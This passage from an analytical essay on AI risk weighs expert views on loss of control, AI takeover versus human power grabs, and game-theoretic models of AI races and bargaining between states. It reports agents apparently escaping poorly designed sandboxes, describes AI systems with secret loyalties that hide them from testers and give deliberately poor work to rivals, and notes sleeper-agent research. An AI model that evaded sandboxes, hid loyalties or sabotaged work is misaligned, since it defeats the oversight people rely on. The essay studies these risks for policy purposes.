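The estimates cover such different events that an average would mean nothing, and several depend on what happens next. Christiano thought the risk would be well above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. According to Nairobi Law Monthly, Hubinger considered the danger from existing models low but worried that AI might soon start improving itself.

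Surveys of AI researchers in general seem to conflict. In a 2023 poll by the research group AI Impacts, half of the respondents put the chance of extinction, or of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 5 per cent or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the poll framed its question. A team at University College London later asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says their answers suggest they are not concerned about an existential threat. Both findings could be right, since a researcher can give a disaster a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about something else.

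Some prominent experts reject the fear. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, told Forlini (2026) that he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He said that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had simply followed instructions, and that the "sandboxes" meant to isolate them were "leaky and horribly designed". LeCun runs an AI company, so he has a commercial interest in the debate, as do the executives he accuses of scaring the public.

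Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, complains that nobody who predicts extinction has explained with "nuance and sophistication" how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human. He also doesn't expect machines to try to take over any time soon. But his main objection is to predictions of extinction, and people could survive under AI systems that had taken all power from their governments.

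Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who see AI as a "normal technology", deny that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. They would rather identify specific dangers, such as cyberattacks by autonomous agents, and build defences against each. They point out that the agents' misbehaviour was discovered while it was still far from causing serious harm. But they concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

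Many people in AI companies take the danger seriously. Fortune (2026) quotes Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, as saying that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, has put the risk as high as 20 per cent, according to Axios. Politicians' views are less clear. ABC News reported that in September 2026 Donald Trump played down the need for a slowdown and told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins".

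*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes beliefs that would lead a government to dismiss the danger of losing control. Under the *dominance doctrine*, the first state or company to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all others. People who hold this view expect superintelligence about as soon as those who fear extinction do, but they assume that its makers will be able to control it. A government that agrees sees an enormous gain from being first and little risk of losing control, which is about the worst combination for cooperation. Under the *replacement doctrine*, AI will take over much human work without overturning the world order. A government that believes this also sees little risk of losing control, but less to gain from rushing.

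### Human takeover or AI takeover

A government that does expect loss of control may still think a rival's victory would be just as bad, or worse. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (January 2025), Davidson considered the related question of whether it would be better for a person using AI to seize control of the world or for AI itself to do so. He leaned towards thinking AI takeover would be better, but with a good deal of uncertainty.

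Davidson first compared a typical human with a typical AI, and expected the AI to live up to human moral standards better. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in humans, and people still benefit from bad behaviour during their lives. Developers can reward an AI for being kind, monitor it far more closely than anyone can monitor a person, and inspect its thinking.

But an AI or a person that seizes control of the world is unlikely to have average values. Davidson pictured two curves showing how good or bad the values of humans and AI systems might be. The AI curve has a higher average but is wider, because people know much less about what a future AI will value. If only those with very bad values would seize power, an AI that did so could have worse values than a human who did, despite the higher AI average.

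He then argued that this picture is misleading, because whether an AI seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects rules and accepts correction, and only partly on what it wants in the long run. A takeover would show that training had failed to make the AI obedient, but it would be much weaker evidence that its other values were bad, since an AI could rebel and still care about human welfare. By contrast, a person who takes over the world is likely to be unusually ruthless and self-obsessed, and might be sadistic or want revenge. Davidson also thought that a human would be more likely to make some huge, stupid mistake, though taking an AI's advice could prevent this.

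He conceded that a ruler with secure power and abundant wealth would have less reason to mistreat people. He also conceded that future AI systems might learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting work done, with only a little training in kindness.

Several replies to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* disputed Davidson's optimism about what an AI would want. They cited training failures, such as one in which a system learned to identify the rulers in medical images instead of the tumours. A commenter who appears to be Hubinger accepted Davidson's view if alignment is easy but not if it is hard. The commenter predicted that developers would increasingly train AI by rewarding results, which would make alignment harder. The Hugging Face break-in fits this worry better than it fits Davidson's picture of kind AI.

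Another commenter argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to cause extinction, because almost no competent human wants everyone dead, while many of the goals an AI might have would lead to everyone's death as a side effect. An opponent answered that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Conquerors have spared people partly because they needed them, and a dictator with capable machines would not. The opponent added that even a large surviving population could be so powerless that its condition would be ethically little different from extinction.

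The commenter replied that tyranny and extinction are extremely different, because people living under a tyrant may one day be free. This is a strong reason to prefer most tyrannies to extinction. It is weaker if AI soldiers and police could make a tyranny permanent, and it doesn't cover a ruler who would deliberately inflict extreme suffering, which another commenter thought could be worse than extinction.

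Governments face a different choice from the one Davidson described. He compared total takeovers, but a country beaten by a rival in AI might lose only markets, influence and pride, with most people's lives largely unchanged. He also judged the outcomes by how good they would be for humanity, whereas a government may care mainly about itself. Most citizens of the losing country would be far better off with a foreign lead in AI than with an AI that no one controlled, but their rulers might be imprisoned or executed, and a leader who expects to die either way has no selfish reason to prefer the rival's victory. Most states probably do consider loss of control worse than a rival's victory, but that depends on what they expect the winner to do to them.

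### Why an actor might still take the risk

A company could accept all of this and still take far too much risk, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Economists call such harm an *externality*, as when a factory saves money by dumping waste into a river and makes people downstream ill.

Suppose a company can release a powerful system now or spend a year making it safer. Releasing it now is worth 10 to the company. Customers also benefit, so the gain to the whole world, including the company, is 50. But an early release adds a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which the company would lose 500 and the whole world would lose 100,000. The company's expected loss is 1 per cent of 500, or 5, which is less than the 10 it gains, so it releases the system. The world's expected loss is 1 per cent of 100,000, or 1,000, which is far more than the 50 it gains.

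The company would accept any added risk below 10/500, or 2 per cent. If it counted everyone's gains and losses, its limit would be 50/100,000, or 0.05 per cent, which is forty times lower. The limits differ because the company gets a fifth of the benefit but suffers only a two-hundredth of the harm, and this is so even if it knows the true odds and considers the catastrophe the worst outcome. In general, an actor that counts only its own gains and losses takes too much risk if its share of the benefit is larger than its share of the harm. If nearly all the benefit went to other people, the same reasoning could make it too cautious.

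The company in this example makes this choice even though it has no rivals, so a truce between competitors would not solve the problem.

A government takes more of the harm into account than a company does, but not all of it. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population and Chinese people about 17 per cent. If each government cared only about its own citizens, the US government would ignore about 96 per cent of the deaths in a global catastrophe and the Chinese government about 83 per cent.

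Experts in the Delphi study also saw a gap between those exposed to AI risks and those who can prevent them. On a five-point scale, they typically rated the vulnerability of AI users and the public at 4 or 5, that of developers at 3 or 4, and that of companies supplying computing power and data at 2. They rated the responsibility of general-purpose AI developers at 4 or 5. These ratings cover many kinds of risk, including fraud and pollution. In a total loss of control, developers would be as exposed as anyone else but would make up a tiny fraction of the victims.

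Other dangerous industries use compulsory standards and legal liability to narrow the gap between exposure and responsibility, but Saeri and colleagues note that these are new or missing in AI. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. Liability could deter incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but it can't help prevent extinction because nobody would survive to sue.

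Leaders may also have personal reasons to gamble. A leader with two years left in office suffers the political damage from a delay now, while a successor may get the credit for its benefits. This incentive is weaker if the disaster could happen during the leader's own term, and Christiano warned in November 2026 of a high risk of AI takeover within three years.

Old age could have a similar effect on a leader who hopes that advanced AI will cure whatever would otherwise kill them. Suppose waiting five years would cut the chance of a fatal disaster from 10 to 2 per cent, and the AI would provide the cure as soon as it arrived. A leader of 80 with a one-in-three chance of dying during the delay would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving if developers hurry and about 65 per cent if they wait. For a leader of 30 with a 1 per cent chance of dying during the delay, the figures are 90 and 97 per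 cent. Selfish leaders of different ages could therefore want opposite policies even if they agreed about every risk. Many old leaders, however, care about their children, their country or their place in history, which would make them more cautious.

Even an actor willing to make sacrifices for safety may doubt that they would reduce the risk much. Christiano told Patel that security at the leading AI companies is too weak, and that if one of them built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, there would be a good chance of it being stolen or leaked. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI both announced slowdowns in September 2026, so some powerful actors are willing to make at least some sacrifice.

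### A weaker claim

The evidence suggests that almost every powerful actor would prefer to avoid a total and permanent loss of control and would sacrifice something to do so. Many would sacrifice much less than the danger to everyone else justifies. It is too strong to claim that every powerful actor expects loss of control, considers it the worst outcome and would sacrifice whatever it takes to prevent it.

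Loss of control may happen even if almost every powerful actor wants to prevent it. If ten companies can each build an AI capable of escaping, and nine of them are careful, the tenth can still cause the disaster. The fewer actors who can build such a system, the less likely that one of them is an exception.

However, people can agree on precautions without agreeing about the danger. LeCun calls incidents like the Hugging Face break-in "totally preventable", and Kapoor and Narayanan want more investment in controlling AI agents. Both positions are reasons to support better sandboxes, and so is Hubinger's fear of extinction. A halt to AI development for several years would be much harder to agree on. A government would probably accept one only if it believed that loss of control was a serious possibility, that losing control would be worse than a rival's victory, and that its rivals would stop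 too.

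## What the contests over power are about

Losing a contest over AI could mean anything from lower sales to conquest, depending on who is competing and for what.

### Four contests

States compete over military strength, wealth and the power to set rules that others must follow. The stakes would be highest if one of them could gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a country with superintelligence might gain this advantage by outgrowing the rest of the world, inventing new weapons or undermining its rivals' ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The post puts the chance above 50 per cent for a country that develops superintelligence alone, though this is a personal judgement with no supporting calculation.

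The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. In his chapter in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, he argues that nobody could test a disarming strike under real conditions, and that the defender could use decoys, vary its behaviour at random and disconnect its systems from networks. If he is right, a country that lost the race would still be too dangerous to invade. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders may act on a fear of such a strike even if the fear is mistaken.

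Companies compete for customers, chips, skilled staff and investment. Several can usually prosper in one market, but AI has some features of a natural monopoly, because building a leading model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, add that a front-runner could extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging their work. Still, a company that loses can sell itself to the winner, its staff can find other jobs, and courts will enforce its contracts, whereas a defeated state has no court to go to.

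Companies and governments compete over who decides how to use the most powerful AI. A government can regulate a company, tax it, break it up or take over its work. In 2024, a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI. A company knows more about its systems than its regulators do and may be able to act faster. Complex US antitrust cases often take years, and US law allows a monopoly if the company has not behaved anti-competitively. Davidson and colleagues describe a scenario, without judging its likelihood, in which a company breaks no laws but outgrows the rest of the economy until it owns most of the country's resources and effectively becomes the government.

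Finally, a person or small group may use AI to take power illegitimately from everyone else. This is called a *power grab*, and heads of state, generals and AI executives are best placed to attempt one.

These contests intensify each other. Fear of a foreign rival gives a government a reason to automate its army quickly, which could make a coup at home easier. If a coup happened in the country that led the world in AI, the coup's leaders might go on to dominate other countries.

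### How a small group could seize power

Kulveit and colleagues fear that replacing human workers and soldiers with AI could gradually disempower people. This replacement could also make a sudden coup easier. Soldiers often refuse to join coups, and Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check in three ways.

An AI workforce could have a *singular loyalty*, meaning that it openly obeys one person or a few. Suppose an army replaces soldiers with robots because of tension with a rival. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority. He later gives an illegal order, and some of the robots carry it out. This could happen even if nobody was planning a coup when the army bought the robots. It is also hard to prevent by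 writing the robots' rules carefully, because in a constitutional crisis the authorities themselves may disagree about what is legal.

An AI could instead have a *secret loyalty*, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to create one. In their scenario, the executive replaces human researchers with AI systems that follow his orders, then tells those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation makes its successors loyal to him too. Outside testers find nothing, either because their AI is weaker or because the company limits what they can examine. Eventually the army buys equipment that runs on the company's AI, and the executive can order that equipment to act.

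Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their goals until they get a chance to act on them. But in April 2025, Davidson and colleagues considered this kind of deception basic and easy to discover. A useful secret loyalty would have to be much more flexible than a hidden trigger for one unusual behaviour, because the AI would need to recognise for itself what would help its master.

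A few people could also gain *exclusive access* to AI that is much better than anyone else's at designing weapons, breaking into computers, planning and persuasion. Rising costs or a government takeover could leave only a few leading projects, or one. Once AI does the research, the leader might widen its lead. Davidson estimated a 40 per cent chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates its own development, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years. Access might also narrow within the leading project, since it would no longer need human researchers and its chief executive could cite security or productivity to demand unrestricted use of the best systems.

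Someone with exclusive access to advanced AI could seize power even if the army didn't already run on AI. They could secretly design and manufacture their own weapons, with no human workers to raise the alarm. A head of state could also use AI to win elections, watch opponents and find gaps in the constitution, removing the checks on his power one by one. He could also hack the army's robots, if it had any.

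The three mechanisms are more dangerous together. Openly obedient AI can build secret loyalties into later systems. A head of state with the best AI adviser can find out in advance which military systems would support a coup, which is much safer than sounding out generals. Secretly loyal AI can deliberately give its master's opponents bad advice and poor work, so that only he has access to its full abilities.

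A plotter might need to control only a small part of the armed forces. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such coups succeed when the rest of the army does not intervene.

This shows how a coup could happen, but not how likely one is. Davidson and colleagues do not say how many leaders would attempt one, and the AI they describe surpasses top human experts in the relevant fields. Coups have been rare in mature democracies, but that record is less reassuring if it depends on soldiers whom AI might replace. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues ranked the centralisation of power and competition between developers among the five most severe of 24 AI risks.

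### Who has a reason to prevent a power grab

Almost everyone would lose from a power grab, but it is not a shared-interest risk, because the person who expects to seize power prefers it to the alternative.

Suppose each faction values sharing power at 4, seizing power for itself at 10 and another faction seizing it at 0. A faction would gain from a rule that prevented all power grabs unless its own chance of winning was above 40 per cent. Only one faction can win, so their chances add up to at most 100 per cent, and no more than two can be above 40. If ten factions compete, at least eight should want the rule.

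Davidson and colleagues make a similar argument using the *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing what position they will hold. Under that condition, even the most powerful leaders have good reason to want protection from coups. In practice, leaders know roughly where they stand, and several may overestimate their chances. As with Bostrom's windfall clause, this is a reason to act early.

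AI also gives a plotter's supporters a reason to hesitate. In an ordinary coup, the officers who help can expect rewards because the new ruler still needs them. A ruler with loyal AI could replace even his closest allies, so allies who understood this would have much the same reason to stop him as his enemies would.

The plotter might also lose, because anyone who hands a coup to AI has to trust it with force when few humans are in a position to control it. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about the report, argues that this would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power. Davidson and colleagues agree that a coup could succeed for a while and then end with misaligned AI taking over. This danger would give plotters a selfish reason to hold back, unless they were sure the AI would obey them.

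### When a contest is truly zero-sum

A contest over a fixed prize is not necessarily zero-sum, because both sides may lose something by fighting over it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two states that must divide 100 dollars. Either can start a war, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of winning all 100. So war is worth 50 minus 20, or 30 dollars, to each side. Any peaceful division that gives each side more than 30 dollars, from 31–69 to 69–31, is better for both than war. Fearon calls the set of these divisions the *bargaining range*.

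If war cost nothing, the two states' expected winnings would always add up to 100 dollars, and the contest would be zero-sum for states that cared only about their average winnings. Even then, two states that disliked risk would both rather have 50 dollars for certain than toss a coin for all 100. So a contest is zero-sum only if no available outcome, including a fight, is better for both sides than another. A contest over rank comes closest to this, since two countries cannot both be first.

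Most AI contests involve wealth and safety as well as rank, so they should have a bargaining range. It is harder to explain why the parties might fail to reach a bargain within it.

### Relative gains

A state may reject a deal that would benefit it because its rival would benefit more. Such a state is concerned with *relative gains*, or how much it gains compared with its rival. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that states often don't cooperate because they fear that a partner who gains more may later become an enemy and use the extra strength against them.

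Grieco expressed the idea in a formula. A state values a deal at its own gain, minus *k* times the amount by which its rival's gain exceeds its own, where *k* measures how much the state cares about that gap. Suppose a deal to share AI research would be worth 4 to state A and 6 to state B. If *k* is 1, A values the deal at 4 − 2, or 2, and accepts. If *k* is 3, A values it at 4 − 6, or −2, and refuses, even though it would gain from the deal.

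Under the same formula, concern for relative gains can turn a shared danger into a contest. Suppose a catastrophe would cost both states 100, while a safe victory for B would give B 100 and leave A as it was. The catastrophe leaves no gap between them, so A values it at −100. A values B's victory at −100*k*, so if *k* is above 1, A prefers the catastrophe.

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal 1991) shows that the problem of relative gains depends heavily on how many states are involved. If A and B are the only two states and care only about the gap between them, no deal can please both, since any deal that moves A ahead moves B behind. With eight other states present, a deal might give A 4, B 6 and the others nothing. A loses 2 relative to B, but it gains 4 while the other nine states gain an average of only 0.67. If A cares about its position among all ten,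 it should accept. A state that refuses such deals also risks watching its competitors make them with each other.

Snidal concluded that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more, though they may still have some effect when a few states are far more important than the rest. This exception matters for AI because the United States and China are far ahead of other countries. Grieco also rejected Snidal's reasoning, objecting in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993) that Snidal's assumptions avoided the argument they were supposed to test. How much the presence of other states eases cooperation will depend on whether the United States and China compare themselves with the whole world or mainly with each other.

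### Which agreement to choose

States that do not care about relative gains may still disagree about which deal to make. An outcome is on the *Pareto frontier* if no available alternative would make one party better off without making another worse off. Two states that are not on the frontier have a common interest in reaching it. Once they are on it, one can gain only if the other loses.

Stephen Krasner argued in a 1991 article, *Global Communications and National Power*, that power largely decides disputes in which every country gains from an agreement but they want different terms. Radio stations that broadcast on the same frequency interfere with each other, so every country gains from some agreement about who uses which frequency. But giving frequencies to the first country that asked suited rich countries, which could use them at once, while poorer countries wanted some held in reserve.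 Krasner argued that power can determine who takes part in the negotiations, what the rules are and what happens to a country that walks away.

A limit on computing power for AI would raise the same difficulty. Suppose one state has five times as much as another, and both would be safer if neither added any more. Freezing both at their current levels would preserve the leader's advantage, while an equal limit would remove it. Each state could sincerely want a limit and still reject the one its rival proposed. They already agree about the danger, so better information about it wouldn't settle the dispute.

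### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two states may agree on how to divide the gains and still be unable to make a deal. A *commitment problem* arises when both sides would prefer a bargain to fighting, but at least one will later have a reason to break it and nobody can enforce it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and there is no sheriff, so neither can safely trust a truce. Repeating the game doesn't help, because someone who has been shot cannot retaliate in the next round.

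Changes in power create a similar problem. Suppose two states are competing for a prize worth 100 that they can enjoy only in the future. Today each has an even chance of winning a war in which it would lose 10, so fighting now is worth 40 to either side. One state, the leader, is about to complete an AI project that will cut its rival's chance of winning to 10 per cent. Fighting will then be worth nothing to the rival, because its expected gain of 10 will only match its losses. The leader offers half the prize in return for being left alone. Both would prefer this to war, since 50 is more than 40. But once the project is finished, the leader can keep the whole prize, because the rival would gain nothing by fighting for its half. If the rival foresees this, it will attack now.

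As Fearon explains, the weaker state in this example fears the peace terms it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It does not have to fear a future attack, and neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or intentions.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) found that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different causes of war. The rising side can compensate its rival for future losses with concessions today if power shifts slowly, but if the shift is fast enough, no concession it could make now would be enough. Davidson's estimate of three years' progress in four months therefore matters for relations between states as well as for coups. The commitment problem becomes easier to manage if progress is slower, or if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons will continue to protect the loser. The rising state could also reduce the problem by giving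 up some of the sources of its new strength.

Some stakes are hard to divide. Fearon's example of an *indivisible* stake is the Spanish throne, which only one prince could hold, and the dispute over it helped cause the Franco-Prussian War. Being the first to build superintelligence looks similar. Fearon did not find indivisibility a very convincing explanation for war, because states can usually compensate the loser with money or concessions on other issues, and in principle they could take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

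Powell argued that indivisible stakes are really another commitment problem. If two states drew lots for the throne, with chances that matched their chances of winning a war, both would do better than by fighting, because they would avoid the war's destruction. But the state that lost the draw might fight anyway. With AI, the greater worry is that the winning state might promise the other a share of the wealth and then refuse to hand it over once it had superintelligence.

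### Whether abundance would soften the conflict

Bostrom's argument that a vast prize should favour a deal depends on some values being easy to satisfy. A person who wants good health, a comfortable home and time with friends could have them all with a tiny fraction of what an economy run by superintelligence might produce. That person would gain enormously from a modest share and hardly anything more from the rest.

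The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, used similar reasoning in a proposal whose aim he called "Paretotopian". The name combines *utopia* with the Pareto frontier, and the proposal looks for futures that nearly every party would consider much better than the present. Suppose two rivals each own half the world's wealth, and AI could multiply the total by a thousand. If they divide the result equally, each one's wealth doubles about ten times. If one of them seizes everything, its wealth doubles about eleven times. A rival that values every doubling equally would gain only one more by winning a fight for everything, and could lose the other ten if it lost.

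The risk of catastrophe strengthens the argument, as long as people value extra wealth less when they already have a lot. Suppose a leader can either race or agree to an even split. Racing carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the leader has a 70 per cent chance of taking everything and otherwise gets nothing. The split carries a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe. Taking everything is worth 1 to the leader, and getting nothing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0.

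If value is proportional to the leader's share, racing is worth 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56, and splitting is worth 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.475, so the leader races. If value is instead the square root of the share, a quarter of everything is half as good as all of it. Racing is still worth 0.56, because the square roots of 1 and 0 are 1 and 0. But half of everything is now worth about 0.71, so splitting is worth 0.95 × 0.71, or 0.67. The leader now prefers to split, although the odds are the same.

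| | Racing | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, if value is proportional to share | 0.56 | 0.475 |
| Leader, if value is the square root of share | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Rival, if value is proportional to share | 0.24 | 0.475 |
| Rival, if value is the square root of share | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The rival, which has only a 30 per cent chance of winning the race, prefers an equal split either way. Even when value is proportional to share, an uneven split could satisfy both. If the leader took 60 per cent, the deal would be worth 0.57 to the leader and 0.38 to the rival, more than either could expect from racing. So although the leader has a reason to reject an equal split, it has no good reason to reject every deal.

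Abundance could also make defeat less frightening. Under the square-root rule, a winner who gave away a tenth of everything would keep 95 per cent of the value of having it all, while the loser would get 32 per cent of that value instead of nothing. Even a slightly generous winner could therefore treat the loser well while giving up little.

How far this applies to real governments depends on what they want. Bostrom acknowledged that the desire for status is a difficulty. A leader who sees an even split as a humiliation may value it at close to 0 and race at almost any odds.

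Security has a similar effect on leaders who don't care about status. A country can be satisfied with its hospitals and houses regardless of what its neighbour has, but whether its army is strong enough depends on the neighbour's army. If both countries become a thousand times richer and keep spending the same share of their income on weapons, neither is safer than before. The square root may therefore describe well how people value comfort but not how a defence ministry values military power.

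Ideals can be even harder to satisfy. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may value the second half of the universe's resources as much as the first, which fits the proportional rule. Others have ideals about how everyone should live. A government that believes its religion or political system should prevail everywhere won't see control of half the world as half a success if it thinks the other half is living in sin or slavery. However, people with different ideals can sometimes trade. If one group cares mostly about how life on Earth is organised and another about what happens in distant galaxies, each could give up what it values less.

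The most serious objection is that a winner may not keep its promise to share. The figures for the even split assume that both sides honour the agreement. Under the square-root rule, the leader would go back to racing if it thought the chance of its rival breaking the agreement and taking everything was more than about 17 per cent. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes the same objection without numbers, arguing that a guarantee that the winner would share its wealth and not dominate others would be far more attractive than risking nuclear war, but that no one can hold a country with a decisive strategic advantage to its word.

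### An AI goal that nobody has a reason to fight over

The same post suggests that the AI itself might supply the missing guarantee, if its makers built it to refuse to help its own country disempower others. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) had already proposed a more ambitious goal along these lines in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He argued that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish they were, and then act where those wishes agree. He said he chose this goal partly to avoid giving people a motive to fight over what the AI would do.

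He asks what advice people would give to someone else building a superintelligence. A man named Dennis may think that he ought to own the world, but nobody else would advise the builder to give it to him. The other advisers can't ask for the world themselves either. The builder will delete their names from the advice before reading it, so they have to recommend a general policy.

Yudkowsky then imagined that the builders were al-Qaeda terrorists who were skilled enough to control their AI and cautious enough to worry about their own mistakes. They ask what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was building one. He would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they need advice that he could accept and that would also correct his deepest errors. Their best argument would be that he would want them to follow the same advice. So they tell him not to trust his present opinions, and to consult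 what all of humanity would want after fuller reflection. The terrorists expect such reflection to lead people to Islam, while the atheist expects something else. They can still agree on the goal, so neither has much reason to stop the other from building the AI first.

This would turn a contest over who builds superintelligence into a shared problem of building it safely. Yudkowsky did not claim that it would always work. He set aside people like Dennis and projects that never question their own judgement, and wrote that he didn't know whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. He worried less about terrorists than about well-meaning researchers, who were more likely to build superintelligence first and whose mistakes could kill everyone, whatever goal they had intended.

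The proposal may fail if people's values would not converge even after ideal reflection, an objection listed in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The AI would then find little agreement to act on, and people would fight over how to combine their wishes. The plan also requires great technical skill. Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends it only to those who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with complicated goals, so it would be least available when the danger of losing control was greatest.

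Those who already hold power have a more selfish objection. A president or chief executive who makes decisions for millions would become one person among eight billion, and might prefer to risk a race. Rivals who did accept the goal would still need to know that the builder had actually given it to the AI. A company could announce that its AI served all of humanity while secretly making it loyal to the chief executive, and Davidson and colleagues expect that outsiders with weaker AI might be unable to tell the difference.

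## How the stakes of winning change the incentive to race

A government will take greater risks to stop a rival from winning the AI race if it expects to be conquered than if it expects to lose only some export markets, even if the technical dangers of hurrying are the same in both cases.

Game theorists capture the difference with a number called *enmity*, written *e*, which measures how much worse an actor finds a rival's safe victory than its own. If an actor's own safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth 0, a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − *e*. An actor with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins. At 0.5, a rival's victory is halfway between its own victory and a catastrophe, and at 1 it is as bad as a catastrophe. Above 1, the actor prefers a catastrophe to a rival's victory, so the catastrophe is no longer a shared-interest risk.

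### Trading safety for speed

The idea comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short paper that much later work builds on. The paper models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

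Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and takes every precaution, so it scores −0.2. A weaker team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.6 scores −0.1. The weaker team wins, with a 40 per cent chance of ruining both.

Teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A team gains little by cutting corners on safety when *µ* is large, because capability then determines who wins, but it can overtake almost any rival by being reckless when *µ* is small.

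Armstrong and colleagues then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own. For example, if two teams have *µ* = 1 and an enmity of 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5 in equilibrium. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 51 per cent. Winning in the rival's place is worth 0.5, because the AI works half the time, so the extra point raises the team's expected payoff by 0.005. But in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, its AI is now one percentage point more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change its safety level.

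For *n* teams, the same reasoning gives a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If the safety level is already below that maximum, doubling either the enmity or the number of teams halves it.

Safety also depends on what the teams know about each other. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong teams have less need to. If they all know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, *e*. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could overtake only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, which would make winning worth 0.3. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5), so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. With an enmity of 1, the same lead gives a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises from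 40 to 70 per cent.

For *µ* = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger regardless of how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. The danger is lowest when they know nothing about either, a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that doesn't know it is behind has no special reason to take risks to catch up.

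Extra teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With *µ* = 6 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

The number of real contenders in AI is uncertain. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though few of these could compete with the leading American and Chinese companies. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds that each company races harder when there are more of them, provided that the extra companies don't change the total hazard. In Gan's illustrative model, three racing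 companies get through the AI "takeoff" period in 18 months, while a common limit on how much they put into research would extend it to 69 months. One company slowing down alone achieves much less. The companies hurry partly because they want to lead and partly because each bears only a share of the danger it adds, and Gan finds that neither motive alone would produce such a fast race.

*Racing to the precipice* uses a simplified model. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, it gives every competitor the same payoff in a disaster. Teams choose only once and cannot decide to build nothing. The model also assumes that precautions always slow teams down, which would be wrong if, as Miles Brundage suggested, safer products also sell better.

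### One set of dangers, three different games

An invented example with two states shows how enmity affects the incentive to race when the physical risks stay fixed. Each state either holds back or races. The chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent if both hold back, 20 per cent if one races and 30 per cent if both do. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins 90 per cent of the time, and two states that make the same choice have equal chances of winning.

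If both hold back, each state avoids catastrophe with probability 0.95 and then loses to its rival half the time, which lowers its payoff by *e*. Each state's expected payoff is therefore 0.95 × (1 − 0.5*e*), or 0.95 − 0.475*e*. The same calculation gives the other values.

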